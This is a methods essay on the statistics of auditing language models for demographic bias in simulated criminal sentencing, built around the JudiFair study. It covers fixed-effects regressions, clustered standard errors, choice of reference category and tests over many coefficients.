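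A temperature of zero also changes what the audit measures. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 90% for the female variant and 60% for the male one, with "18" taking the rest. At zero, both defendants get 12 months and the audit finds no difference. At a temperature of 1, over many runs, the woman's sentence would average 12.6 months and the man's 14.4. If the probabilities of "12" were instead 51% for the woman and 49% for the man, their sentences would differ by six months at zero, although the averages at a temperature of 1 would differ by only about four days. Zero is sensible for testing a system that a court would run at zero, but as a way of removing noise it can hide or exaggerate differences between the variants.

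Repeated runs show how much of a difference comes from chance. Liu's ten runs were clearly necessary, since answers about the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 on a ten-point scale. For JudiFair, Hu and colleagues describe repeated runs only for testing the prompt.

Whether to spend money on more runs or more cases depends on the question. If a researcher runs each variant m times in each of n cases, the standard error of the average contrast is approximately

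√[(τ² + 2σ²/m) / n],

where τ is how much the real difference varies from case to case and σ is how much repeated answers to one variant vary. Take τ as 1 month and σ as 3 months. With 1,100 cases and one run each, the standard error is 0.13 months. Ten runs each bring it down to 0.05, but ten times as many cases with one run each would bring it to 0.04 for the same number of queries. New cases are the better purchase for estimating an average. Only repeated runs, though, can show whether the inserted sentence or chance changed the answer in a particular case.

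### How often the answer changes

Besides the average difference, Hu and colleagues calculate an *inconsistency rate*, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when the attribute's value changes. They calculate this share, p_l, for each attribute l and then take a weighted average over all N attributes:

inconsistency = (Σ w_l p_l) / (Σ w_l), with both sums running from l = 1 to N.

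The weight w_l is the effective sample size, so attributes with more usable cases count for more. If the answer changes in 150 of 1,000 cases for gender and in 160 of 800 for occupation, the rates are 15% and 20%, and the weighted average is 310 out of 1,800, or about 17%.

The inconsistency rate counts changes in the sentence without recording their direction or size. Suppose that the sentence changes in 20 of 100 cases, which gives a rate of 20%. If the female variant gets one month less in all 20, the average contrast is minus 0.2 months. If it gets one month less in ten and one month more in the other ten, the average contrast is zero, but the rate is still 20%. A change of one month also counts the same as a change of ten years.

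Although blunt, a rate that compares whole answers can count a change from 180 months to life imprisonment, which the regression on months misses. It can also show that a model treats individual defendants erratically even when the average looks fair.

Attributes with more values may have higher inconsistency rates because the answer has more chances to change. Suppose that each variant has a 5% chance of departing from the model's usual answer, whatever the inserted sentence says, and that a case counts as inconsistent if any of its variants differs. An attribute with two values would then have a rate of about 10%, and one with four values, such as religion, about 19%. To estimate how much of a measured rate comes from this random variation, the researcher can send as many identical copies of each case file as the attribute has values and count how often the answers differ. A stricter test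 is to compare the rate with the effect of harmless rewording.

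## The regression and what its coefficients estimate

To measure the direction and size of the changes that the inconsistency rate only counts, Hu and colleagues run a linear regression for each attribute and each model. For case i and value j of the attribute, it has the form

ln(1 + S_ij) = γ_i + Σ_k α_k D_jk + ε_ij,

where the sum runs over every value k except the reference category.

S_ij is the sentence in months that the model gives to the variant of case i with value j. The intercept γ_i is the case fixed effect, which all variants of case i share. D_jk is the indicator variable for value k, and α_k is its coefficient. The error ε_ij is the part of S_ij that the other terms don't explain.

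If the attribute is the defendant's gender and male is the reference category, the regression has two indicators, one for female and one for non-binary. Both are 0 for the male variant, so its predicted value is γ_i, and the prediction for the female variant is γ_i + α_female. α_female is therefore the average gap between the female and male variants, in logs.

The regression contains no controls for the offence, the defendant's criminal record or the plea, because these are identical in every variant of a case and γ_i already includes their effect. If a researcher added the number of previous convictions, the software would drop it because it never varies within a case. γ_i also includes the effect of facts that nobody has coded, such as how vividly the file describes an injury.

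With 1,100 cases, each attribute has up to 1,100 intercepts. Software can subtract each case's average from its outcomes and indicators, then run an ordinary regression on what is left, which avoids estimating the intercepts one by one. Hu and colleagues use REGHDFE, an add-on to the statistics program Stata that handles many intercepts efficiently.

### Three cases worked by hand

Suppose a model gives these sentences, in months, to three variants of three cases:

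| Case | Male | Female | Non-binary | Female minus male, in logs | Non-binary minus male, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 12 | ln 12 − ln 13 = −0.080 | 0 |
| B | 36 | 36 | 33 | 0 | ln 34 − ln 37 = −0.085 |
| C | 120 | 108 | 120 | ln 109 − ln 121 = −0.104 | 0 |
| Average | | | | −0.061 | −0.028 |

The averages in the last row are exactly the coefficients that the regression produces. When every case has one usable sentence for every value, the coefficient for value k among n cases is

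α_k = (1/n) Σ_i [ln(1 + S_ik) − ln(1 + S_i,ref)].

Because the regression uses the logarithm of sentence length, the one-month reduction in case A affects the coefficient almost as much as the twelve-month reduction in case C. Making female the reference category would change the coefficients but not the sentences used to estimate them.

In the example, the estimated intercept for case A is 2.568, so the regression predicts 2.507 for its female variant. The actual value is ln 12, or 2.485, which leaves an error of −0.022. Some of this error could be chance variation in the model's answers, and some could be a real difference between this case and the average case.

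The simple formula no longer gives the regression coefficient when variants are missing. Suppose the model refuses to sentence the female variant of case C. The average difference between female and male in the two remaining pairs is −0.040, but the regression coefficient is −0.033.

The discrepancy arises because the regression also uses an indirect comparison through the non-binary variants. In cases A and B, the female variants average 0.002 above the non-binary ones, and across all three cases the non-binary variants average 0.028 below the male ones. Adding these differences gives an indirect estimate of −0.026 for female minus male. The regression averages this with the direct estimate of −0.040 to get −0.033.

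Combining the two estimates would be a good use of the data if the gaps between values were the same in every case. Here the non-binary gap averages −0.042 in cases A and B but is zero in case C, so the female coefficient partly reflects how the model treats non-binary defendants. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) shows that in a regression with several treatments, each treatment's coefficient can include effects of the other treatments, even when a separate intercept for each group removes all confounding. This can happen when the treatments occur in different proportions in different groups. A complete set of variants avoids the problem because each value appears exactly once per case.

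How much the problem matters depends on the data. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed Project STAR, an experiment that assigned pupils to small classes, classes with a teaching aide or ordinary classes. They found considerable potential for bias but very little actual bias. One of their remedies, which is easy to apply in a sentencing audit, is to compare each value with the reference category in a separate regression that uses only those two variants. In the example, this gives −0.040 again. An attribute with only two values doesn't have the problem, because a case that loses one variant no longer has a pair to compare.

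However, neither −0.033 nor −0.040 is close to the original −0.061, because the missing pair had the largest difference and no regression can recover it.

### What has to be true

To interpret α_female as the average effect of describing the defendant as female instead of male, a researcher has to assume four things.

The edit must change only the attribute. If the female variant is also longer or clumsier, the coefficient includes the effect of those differences too. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines this problem by comparing each change of race with a harmless rewording of similar size.

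The queries must not influence each other. This is hard to ensure in human audits, because an employer who receives the same résumé twice may notice. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of peer review, submitted one manuscript to GPT-4o-mini 80,000 times for each prompt, varying the author's name, institution and field. This works only because the model retains nothing between sessions. But commercial assistants increasingly keep names and past conversations, as *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) points out. An auditor who sends case files through an ordinary user account with memory turned on could let one query affect another without noticing.

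The regression assumes that whether a sentence is missing does not depend on what the sentence would have been. Life sentences are the obvious threat to this assumption because JudiFair's main regression leaves them out.

The last assumption is that the 1,100 judgments resemble the cases that courts will give to the model. If they don't, even a perfect comparison applies only to those judgments. Chinese courts published judgments much less consistently before 2014, when a rule requiring them to publish most judgments took effect. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without cases filed before that year. At a temperature of zero, the number of significant results fell from 387 to 376. We would expect a small fall with fewer cases, so the older judgments do not seem to explain the results. The check does not cover judgments that courts never published.

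With complete data, α_k is the average effect across cases, and it may combine large reductions in some cases with increases in others. The regression does not assume that the effect is the same in every case.

### Clustering by case

Three cases are far too few for a conclusion, but they show that the coefficient's precision depends on how much the difference between the female and male variants varies from case to case. The differences here are −0.080, 0 and −0.104, with a standard deviation of 0.055. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of 0.032. The coefficient is 1.95 standard errors from zero, which with only three cases means a p-value of 0.19.

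This calculation is a *paired t-test*. A researcher who ignored the pairing and treated the three male and three female sentences as six unrelated cases would get the same coefficient of −0.061 but a standard error of 0.91. Most of that standard error comes from the difference between a 12-month case and a 120-month case, which has nothing to do with gender. Pairing also helps in evaluations that compare two models on the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

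Hu and colleagues cluster their standard errors by case, which treats cases rather than individual answers as independent pieces of evidence. The calculation combines the errors of all variants of a case, then measures how much these combined errors vary between cases. When no variants are missing, the result equals the standard error of the paired t-test, apart from a small adjustment for the number of cases.

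For an attribute with two values and one answer per variant, clustering the standard errors makes hardly any difference. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) explain in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* that the software's usual correction for the number of intercepts then gives the same answer as clustering. This fits JudiFair's results, where Hu and colleagues also tried unclustered standard errors that allow some sentences to vary more than others and again found 387 significant attributes.

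Repeated runs make clustering essential. If 100 cases each have a male and a female variant, and each variant is run ten times at a temperature of zero with identical answers, the researcher has 2,000 rows of data but no more information than the 200 rows from a single run of each variant. Without clustering, the standard error would be more than four times too small. *evalci* (2026) reports that in real evaluations that sample the same item repeatedly, correctly clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

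Standard errors should be clustered by case, because clustering the ten answers by variant isn't enough. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar show that in a paired experiment with an intercept for each pair, clustering by the members of the pair instead of by the pair gives half the correct variance. This raises the false positive rate of a 5% test to 16.5%. They re-analysed 372 regressions from economics experiments of this type and found significant effects in 162 with the original method, but in only 109 when they clustered by pair. A case in a sentencing audit corresponds to a pair in these experiments, and its variants correspond to the members.

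An alternative that needs less theory is to repeatedly resample whole cases with replacement, recalculate the coefficient for each sample and measure how much it varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

Clusters larger than a case can also make sense. If a model is lenient to women in every theft case but in no drug case, 300 thefts provide less evidence about crime in general than 300 varied offences would. When Hu and colleagues clustered by type of crime, the number of significant attributes rose slightly, to 393.

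The JustEva toolkit automates this analysis. According to Xue and colleagues, it sends the variants to the model through OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, and stores the answers. It then calls Stata from Python to run the regressions with case intercepts and clustered standard errors, and exports the results as charts and spreadsheets. Its summary reports how many attributes have significant coefficients. In a test with 65 attributes, there were 27 for GLM 4 and 30 each for Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5. This count doesn't show how large the differences are, and users also have to allow for the number of tests.

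### Tests that use only ranks or directions

Unlike a paired t-test on logs, a *sign test* does not depend on the choice of ln(1 + months). It discards the cases in which the sentence stays the same and checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. If the sentence changes in 150 of 1,000 cases, and the woman's is shorter in 90 and longer in 60, the p-value is about 0.02. Like the inconsistency rate, the test can include changes to life imprisonment.

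The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the changes, by ranking them from smallest to largest. Ranking limits the influence of a few very large changes, but the ranks still depend on whether the researcher measures changes in months or in logs. Both tests discard pairs in which the sentence doesn't change, and these may be most of the pairs in a sentencing audit. In the three cases above, only two pairs differ, so neither test can produce a p-value below 0.5.

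A test on the changed cases is also narrower than the regression, because it measures the direction of the changes but not how often they occur. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) applies both methods to four models that judged who was at fault in personal disputes. Llama-70B had the fewest verdict changes, at 2,345 compared with 8,590 for Qwen-32B, but its changes favoured women more heavily than any other model's did. Their direction alone would make Llama-70B look the most biased, even though gender seldom affected its verdict. The paper's regression uses all the examples, including those in which the verdict stayed the same. In that regression, describing the writer of the post as a woman reduced the odds of a guilty verdict in all four models.

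### Mixed-effects models

Many audits use a *mixed-effects model* instead of estimating a separate intercept for each case. The model assumes that the case intercepts come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread. The terminology is confusing because statisticians who use these models call the intercepts "random effects" and reserve "fixed effects" for coefficients that apply to all cases, such as α_female.

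Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published an early example for language models, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as approving a mortgage or granting parole, and filled in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions. Their outcome was the log odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

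The baseline was a white, 60-year-old man. Tamkin and colleagues chose white and male because these groups have historically been privileged, and 60 because it was the average of the ages they used. A coefficient of 1 for another group would mean a rise in the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white over this baseline, and disfavoured people over 60.

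Tamkin and colleagues' model also lets the effect of each demographic attribute vary between questions, so it can estimate both the average racial gap and how that gap differs between, for example, loan and visa decisions. For the averages, simply subtracting the baseline's average score from each group's gave very similar estimates and error bars to the model's, because every question had every combination of demographic attributes.

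In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) adapted these questions to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. They used beta regression, which is designed for outcomes between 0 and 1, with a 65-year-old European-American man as the reference. They gave each request its own intercept but assumed that the demographic gaps were the same in every request. If the gaps vary, the standard errors will tend to be too small.

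In a sentencing audit, a mixed-effects model could estimate how much the gender gap varies between cases, which a single coefficient doesn't show. JudiFair's main data are not well suited to this, because an attribute with two values and one answer per variant gives a single difference per case. Only repeated runs could separate real differences between cases from chance. Separate intercepts for each case seem the better default for estimating averages, because they require no assumption about how severity is distributed across cases.

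### Changing several attributes at once

JudiFair changes one attribute and leaves the others as they are in the file. A *factorial design* instead creates every combination of several attributes. Suppose that a model gives these sentences in a theft case:

| Defendant | Worker | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 12 months | 14 months |
| Female | 11 months | 17 months |

Starting from the male worker, a researcher who changes only gender finds a reduction of one month, and one who changes only occupation finds an increase of two. Adding these together predicts 13 months for an unemployed woman, but the model gives her 17. The extra four months are the *interaction*. To estimate it, a regression needs a further term, the product of the two indicators:

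sentence = 12 − 1 × female + 2 × unemployed + 4 × female × unemployed.

The average effect of gender now depends on what share of defendants are unemployed. If 80% of the original files describe employed defendants, changing only gender in those files gives an average effect of −0.2 months. A factorial design with equal numbers of employed and unemployed defendants gives +1 month. Each estimate is correct for its own mix of defendants.

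Researchers who vary several attributes at once usually report the *average marginal component effect*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the outcome when one attribute moves from its reference value to another, with the other attributes held fixed and then averaged over their distribution. The researcher chooses that distribution in a designed experiment, but in JudiFair it comes from the judgments, which is an advantage if they resemble the cases a court will handle.

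*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a full factorial design to compare combinations of attributes. The experiment crossed gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two values each, in applications for credit, a job interview and a rented flat. Eighteen models rated each of the 32 applicants ten times in each setting, on a scale from 0 to 100. White men without a degree had the lowest average rating of the eight combinations of gender, race and education in all three settings.

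Interactions contribute little to that result. For job interviews, the average marginal effects were 0.37 points for women, 1.14 for Black applicants and 2.13 for people with degrees. Each value appears equally often, so if the effects simply add, White men without degrees should average 92.86, which is the overall average of 94.68 minus half the sum of the three effects (1.82 points). Their actual average was 92.71. The same calculation for credit and housing also comes within about 0.1 points of the actual averages. Changing one attribute at a time would probably have identified the same group, although only the factorial design could confirm it.

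Chupilkin's standard errors are clustered by model, so they describe uncertainty about how other models would behave. But each setting has only one application, with the same income or work experience for everyone, so the experiment offers almost no evidence on whether the gaps would persist with a weaker applicant. Hu and colleagues instead use many cases and fit a separate regression for each model.

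A factorial design can also cross an extralegal attribute with a legal one. *Judge AI* repeated an experiment that varied both how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the conviction. In two of the four versions, sympathy and precedent favored opposite outcomes, so researchers could see which one the decision followed. JudiFair has no comparable legal attribute against which to judge the size of its coefficients.

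Crossing attributes uses queries efficiently, even without a product term in the regression, because every answer provides information about all the attributes. Gaebler and colleagues crossed race with gender and estimated both effects in one linear model. Because that model has no product term, it gives a single racial gap for men and women together.

In a balanced design with two attributes, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect, so estimating the interaction with equal precision requires about four times as many cases. Crossing all 65 of JudiFair's attributes would be impossible, because even with only two values each, they would produce about 37 billion billion variants of a single case. A researcher could draw combinations at random instead, but a file with 65 inserted sentences about details such as each person's religion and savings would look nothing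 like a real judgment.

Changing one attribute at a time keeps each variant close to a real file and lets anyone trace a coefficient to a single changed sentence. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a first search through 65 attributes. A sensible follow-up would test the few attributes with the largest effects in combination, along with pairings that are suspect for legal or historical reasons, such as gender and unemployment.

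## Reading a coefficient against the reference category

The coefficient for "female" depends as much on the reference sentence, "Defendant is male", as on "Defendant is female", so readers need to know the reference category to interpret it.

### Why one value has no coefficient

The regression can't estimate coefficients for male, female and non-binary and also an intercept for each case. If it tried, adding 1 to every intercept and subtracting 1 from all three coefficients would leave every predicted sentence unchanged. The same is true of any other constant c:

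γ_i + α_k = (γ_i + c) + (α_k − c).

Different sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well. Setting one coefficient, such as α_male, to zero leaves only one possible set, and every other coefficient for that attribute is then a difference from it. Hu and colleagues leave out one value for each of their 65 attributes, which reduces 161 values to 96 coefficients per model.

A coefficient measures the difference between a group and the reference category. With men as the reference, a negative coefficient for women could mean that the model is lenient to women or that it is harsh to men, and the regression fits equally well either way. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the sentences are reasonable. A model that gives women sentences 10% shorter than men's may still give both groups twice what a court would.

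### From logs to percentages

To convert a coefficient b into a percentage difference, calculate

100 × (exp(b) − 1).

For Gemini Flash 1.5, the coefficient for female defendants relative to male defendants is +0.108, so women's sentences are about 11% longer than men's. For Mistral NeMo, the coefficient for ethnic minority defendants relative to Han defendants is −0.14, so minority defendants' sentences are about 13% shorter.

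The sign of a coefficient depends on which value is the reference. Hu and colleagues write that models influenced by the defendant's gender generally treat women more leniently, but the coefficient for Gemini Flash 1.5 indicates the opposite. If someone swapped the two gender labels by mistake, "11% longer" should be "10% shorter", and a reader couldn't detect the error from the rest of the row.

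The formula is approximate because the outcome is ln(months + 1), so the percentage applies to the sentence plus one month. For a reference sentence of S months, the exact percentage is the formula's result multiplied by (1 + 1/S). The approximation is poor only for very short sentences. With a coefficient of +0.108, a sentence of 12 months becomes 13.5, or 12.4% longer, and a sentence of 120 months becomes 133.8, or 11.5% longer.

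The percentage also differs from the change in the average number of months. In the three-case example from the regression, the coefficient of −0.061 means women's sentences are 6.0% shorter. But the average sentence falls by 7.7%, from 56 months for men to 51.7 for women, because the longest sentence loses the most months. A reader interested in total time in prison needs the 7.7% figure.

### Making female the reference

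The same three cases show what happens when the researcher changes the reference:

| Value | Coefficient with male as reference | Meaning | Coefficient with female as reference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0 | reference | +0.061 | 6.3% longer |
| Female | −0.061 | 6.0% shorter | 0 | reference |
| Non-binary | −0.028 | 2.8% shorter | +0.033 | 3.4% longer |

Every coefficient rises by 0.061 and every intercept falls by the same amount. For case A, the intercept drops from 2.568 to 2.507, and the prediction for the male variant is now 2.507 + 0.061 = 2.568. The predictions and errors do not change.

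Reversing the comparison turns "6.0% shorter" into "6.3% longer" because the two percentages have different bases. The difference hardly matters here, but it grows with the size of the coefficient. JudiFair's results for LFM 7B include a coefficient of −0.513 for a judge with no savings against a judge with a million yuan. A writer could report that sentences are 40% shorter under the judge without savings or 67% longer under the rich one. Both are correct, though the second sounds much worse. Log coefficients avoid this problem because reversing the comparison changes only their sign.

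### Contrasts that the tables leave out

Changing the reference category changes which comparisons the reader sees only when an attribute has more than two values. JudiFair compares Islam, Buddhism and Christianity only with atheism. In the results for Nova Micro, the coefficient is −0.109 for a Muslim judge and +0.074 for a Christian one. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.183, so sentences are about 17% shorter under the Muslim judge than under the Christian one. This gap is larger than either of the printed ones, but the table doesn't include it or its p-value.

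JudiFair has 40 attributes with two values, 19 with three and six with four. That makes 133 possible pairs of values, and the regressions directly estimate the difference for 96 of them. The other 37 include farmers versus unemployed people and homosexual versus bisexual defendants.

Sometimes the published coefficients omit the comparison that motivated the test. Hu and colleagues introduce their study by noting that human judges may be biased against people without a lawyer, and ask whether models share this bias. One of their inserted sentences is "Defendant has no defender", but their list of values for this attribute contains only appointed and privately retained defenders. The published coefficients therefore can't show whether models are biased against defendants without a lawyer.

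The choice of reference can also change how many coefficients are significant. GLM 4 Flash gave sentences 2.5% to 3% shorter when the prosecutor was Muslim, Buddhist or Christian than when the prosecutor was an atheist, and all three p-values were below 0.03. With Christianity as the reference, the coefficients would be +0.005 for Islam, +0.003 for Buddhism and +0.030 for atheism. Probably only the last would be significant, so the same data would yield one finding about atheist prosecutors instead of three about religious ones.

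The choice of reference category can change how many attributes a researcher counts as biased, not just how many coefficients. Suppose that the average log sentence is 3.58 for farmers, 3.60 for workers and 3.62 for unemployed people, and that the standard error of every contrast is 0.015. With workers as the reference, both coefficients have a p-value of 0.18, so the researcher concludes that occupation makes no significant difference. With farmers as the reference, the coefficient for unemployed people is 0.04, which is significant, with a p-value of 0.008.

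### Testing and reporting all the values

A *joint test* gives the attribute a single p-value by asking whether all its coefficients could be zero together. Its statistic is

W = a′ V⁻¹ a,

where a is the list of coefficients and V is the matrix of their variances and covariances. (A covariance measures how far the errors in two estimates tend to move together.) W is the same whichever value the researcher leaves out. In the occupation example it is 7.1, which gives a p-value of 0.03 with any of the three references. This makes a joint test the natural basis for counting biased attributes. However, it doesn't show which values differ or by how much.

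For that, the researcher can report every pairwise contrast. This is easy for the researcher, who can rerun the regression with another reference. A reader with only the published table can subtract the coefficients but can't calculate the standard error of the difference, which is

√[variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance].

Published tables rarely include covariances. Gayle and Lambert (2007), in *Using Quasi-variance to Communicate Sociological Results from Statistical Models*, show how this can mislead readers who compare two categories when neither is the reference. They used nearly 1.1 million British census records to predict whether people in each English region reported good health, with the North East as the reference. The coefficient was 0.09 for the North West (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.11) and 0.12 for Yorkshire and the Humber (0.10 to 0.14).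 Both intervals describe a comparison with the North East, and uncertainty about the North East widens both, so their overlap doesn't show that the two regions are alike. After allowing for the covariance, Gayle and Lambert found a standard error of 0.0083 for the difference between the two regions, and a p-value of 0.001.

Ignoring the covariance can also make a contrast look more precise than it is. In the three-case example, the standard errors are 0.032 for female against male and 0.028 for non-binary against male. Combining them without the covariance gives 0.042 for non-binary against female, but the correct figure is 0.059. The non-binary variant received a shorter sentence only in the case where the female variant did not, so the gap between the two varies more from case to case.

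*Quasi-variances* let a reader calculate these standard errors without the full matrix. Firth (1998), in *QV Calculator*, describes software that gives every value, including the reference, a number t, chosen so that

variance of (coefficient i − coefficient j) ≈ t_i + t_j.

One of Firth's examples is about damage to five types of ship. Types 2 and 3 have quasi-variances of 0.0127 and 0.140, and the square root of their sum gives a standard error of 0.391 for the difference between the two coefficients. The full covariance matrix gives 0.387, while ignoring the covariance gives 0.486.

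Five quasi-variances thus replace ten standard errors, and for the ten English regions, ten quasi-variances replace 45. The reduction is smaller in a sentencing audit, because none of JudiFair's attributes has more than six pairs of categories. It would be simpler to print all 133 contrasts for each model in an appendix, with their standard errors. Testing more contrasts also produces more false positives, which the researcher has to allow for.

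Auditors can instead report the average outcome for each value of the attribute, which requires no reference category. In the three-case example, the averages are 56 months for men, 51.7 for women and 55 for non-binary defendants. Unlike a coefficient, these averages also show how severe the model's sentences are.

Average sentences are especially useful for comparing models. Suppose model X gives men an average of 20 months, women 23 and non-binary defendants 22, while model Y gives everyone 20. With male as the reference, the coefficient for non-binary defendants, measured in months, is 2 higher in X than in Y, so X looks harsher toward them. With female as the reference, it is 1 lower, so X looks more lenient. The averages show that X gives non-binary defendants two months more than Y does.

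*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) identified this problem in published surveys that asked people to judge profiles of, for example, political candidates. Researchers had compared coefficients between groups of respondents to learn which group liked a feature more. Leeper and colleagues show that the sign, size and significance of these differences can be arbitrary, and recommend averages and a joint test instead.

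In a paired audit, the uncertainty of an average is a poor guide to the uncertainty of a contrast. The standard error of the men's average log sentence in the three cases is 0.64, about twenty times that of the gap between women and men, because it includes variation between cases, which pairing removes from the gap. Error bars around each average would therefore hide nearly every effect that the pairing was designed to detect, so a report that gives the averages should also give the standard errors of the contrasts.

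### Which value should be the reference

Researchers who publish all the contrasts can choose any reference they like. Most publish only some, so the choice affects what readers learn. These are some of the references in JudiFair:

| Attribute | Reference | Values compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | male | female, non-binary |
| Ethnicity | Han | ethnic minority |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual | homosexual, bisexual |
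| Religion | atheist | Muslim, Buddhist, Christian |
| Political background | ordinary citizen | Communist Party member, member of another party |
| Occupation | worker | farmer, unemployed |
| Education | high school or above | below high school |
| Savings | a million yuan | none |
| Court level | primary | intermediate, higher |
| Lay assessors | present | absent |
| Pre-trial conference | none | held |

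For gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, the reference is the socially dominant group. In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) object to this practice. They examined tables in two leading American social science journals and found that the reference included White people in 92% of the tables with a race variable and was male in 76% of those with a gender variable. Half of the race tables and 79% of the gender tables didn't state the reference.

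They worry mainly that using a dominant group as the reference category makes that group look normal and everyone else look like a deviation. They cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" made readers more likely to stereotype, because it presents boys as the standard. A table that compares everyone with White men also makes results for other groups harder to work out, especially in a regression with interactions, where the expected outcome for women who are not White takes the most arithmetic.

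Any reference category gives the same predictions and the same gaps between groups. Johfre and Freese accept this but argue that the choice still affects how readers interpret the results. They are right about attributes with three or more values, because readers can't recover the standard errors for gaps between two non-reference groups. Ethnicity in JudiFair has only two values, so the objection there is only about how people think. There is also a reason to use the dominant group as the reference in a discrimination audit, since the concern is usually that the minority is treated worse.

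Johfre and Freese would keep a theoretically justified baseline, such as the control group in an experiment. They recommend using the lowest category as the reference when categories express a quantity, and the absence of the attribute when the choice is yes or no. JudiFair follows these rules for court level and pre-trial conferences but does the opposite for education, savings and lay assessors. A reader therefore has to check each row of the table to see whether a positive coefficient corresponds to more of the attribute or less.

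When no category is a natural baseline, Johfre and Freese suggest choosing the one that makes the coefficients positive, because positive numbers are easier to understand. This works less well for an audit of many models. The coefficient for female defendants is +0.108 in Gemini Flash 1.5 and −0.045 in Qwen2.5 72B, so the two models would need different references for both coefficients to be positive. In such cases, Johfre and Freese recommend keeping the single reference that makes the most coefficients positive. Using the same reference for every model seems more important than the sign, and male is an acceptable choice if the table also gives the average for each group.

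They also propose comparing each group with the overall average. In the three-case example, this gives +0.030 for men, −0.032 for women and +0.002 for non-binary defendants. In survey data, a large group pulls the overall average towards itself, which makes the group look closer to normal than it is. An audit with a complete set of variants avoids that distortion because each value appears equally often.

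The value in the original file differs from case to case, which makes it a poor reference category even though the researcher wants to know what would change if the defendant were someone else. Suppose that 80% of the defendants are men and the model always gives women one month less. Switching every defendant to the other gender lowers the sentence by a month in 80% of the cases and raises it by a month in the rest, for an average change of −0.6 months. That average depends on the share of men in the files as well as on how the model treats women. The original value is more useful for checking separately whether a model reacts to an inserted sentence that contradicts the file.

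A version that leaves the attribute unstated is the closest thing to a control group. It is the best reference for the judge's savings, since it shows the effect of mentioning them at all, but it is less suitable for the defendant's gender. A model may treat a defendant of unstated gender as a man, and the coefficient for "male" would then be close to zero because the inserted sentence added no information.

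### What "no savings" can show about poverty

Several models give shorter sentences to defendants with no savings than to those with a million yuan. For Mistral NeMo the coefficient is −0.128, a reduction of about 12%. This contrast doesn't show that the model is lenient to the poor.

Suppose a model gives 30 months to a defendant with no savings and 34 months to one with a million yuan, which is a coefficient of −0.121. If it also gives 30 months when the file doesn't mention savings, it is adding four months for wealth. If it gives 34, it is taking four months off for having no savings. JudiFair has no version of the file that omits savings, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

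"No savings" is also a narrow description of poverty. A defendant without savings may have a good salary or own a house, and a poor defendant may have a little money in the bank. The label Hu and colleagues use for this value in their results, "Penniless", is stronger than the inserted sentence, "Defendant has no savings". The contrast shows that the model responds to a large difference in savings, and in which direction. To learn how it treats a typical poor defendant, a researcher would need to test intermediate amounts of savings and other signs of hardship, such as debt or a low income.

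### Rows that cannot be read as printed

A few rows in the JudiFair preprint list the same category as both the value and the reference. The rows for recusal, a request that a judge step aside from the case, have "Recusal Applied" in both columns. Elsewhere Hu and colleagues list "No Recusal Applied" as the reference, so this is probably a typing error. If so, the coefficient of −0.091 for Qwen2.5 72B means that the model's sentences are 8.7% shorter when the defendant has asked a judge to step aside. If the labels were reversed, it would mean that those sentences are 9.5% longer.

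The rows for age are harder to interpret because both columns say only "Age", as does the list of values. The coefficient for the prosecutor's age in Llama 3.1 8B is +0.23, which would make one set of sentences about 26% longer than the other. But the row doesn't show which ages are compared, or even whether the longer sentences go with older or younger prosecutors.

The instructions for building the variants don't settle this. They allow new ages both above and below the original, so even a coefficient for "new age" against "original age" would mix older and younger people. Hu and colleagues also note that court records don't contain the personal details of judges and prosecutors, so it is unclear what a prosecutor's original age could be. If the reference was a file that gave no age, the 26% might measure the effect of mentioning an age at all. Choosing between these readings requires the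 underlying data or code. A new audit could avoid the problem by using fixed ages, such as 30 and 55, and naming one as the reference.

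## Judging many coefficients at once

JudiFair's regressions give 96 coefficients for each model, and Hu and colleagues call a coefficient significant if its p-value is below 0.1. If no attribute affected a model on average, about 96 × 0.1 = 9.6 of its coefficients would still be significant by chance. To interpret a count of 20, a reader needs to know how often chance alone would produce that many.

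### The Bernoulli test

Hu and colleagues answer with what they call a Bernoulli test. A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes, here a significant result, which has probability q under pure chance, or a non-significant one. If the N tests are independent and no attribute has an effect, the probability of k or more significant results is

p = Σ C(N, x) q^x (1 − q)^(N − x), with x running from k to N.

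C(N, x) is the number of ways to choose x tests out of N. In Hu and colleagues' formula, the last exponent contains an undefined L where N should be. Xue and colleagues give the correct formula in the JustEva paper, and the published p-values fit the correct formula.

With 96 tests and a significance threshold of 0.1, an average of 9.6 results would be significant by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The probability of 12 or more such results is 25%, of 16 or more 2.9%, and of 20 or more 0.1%.

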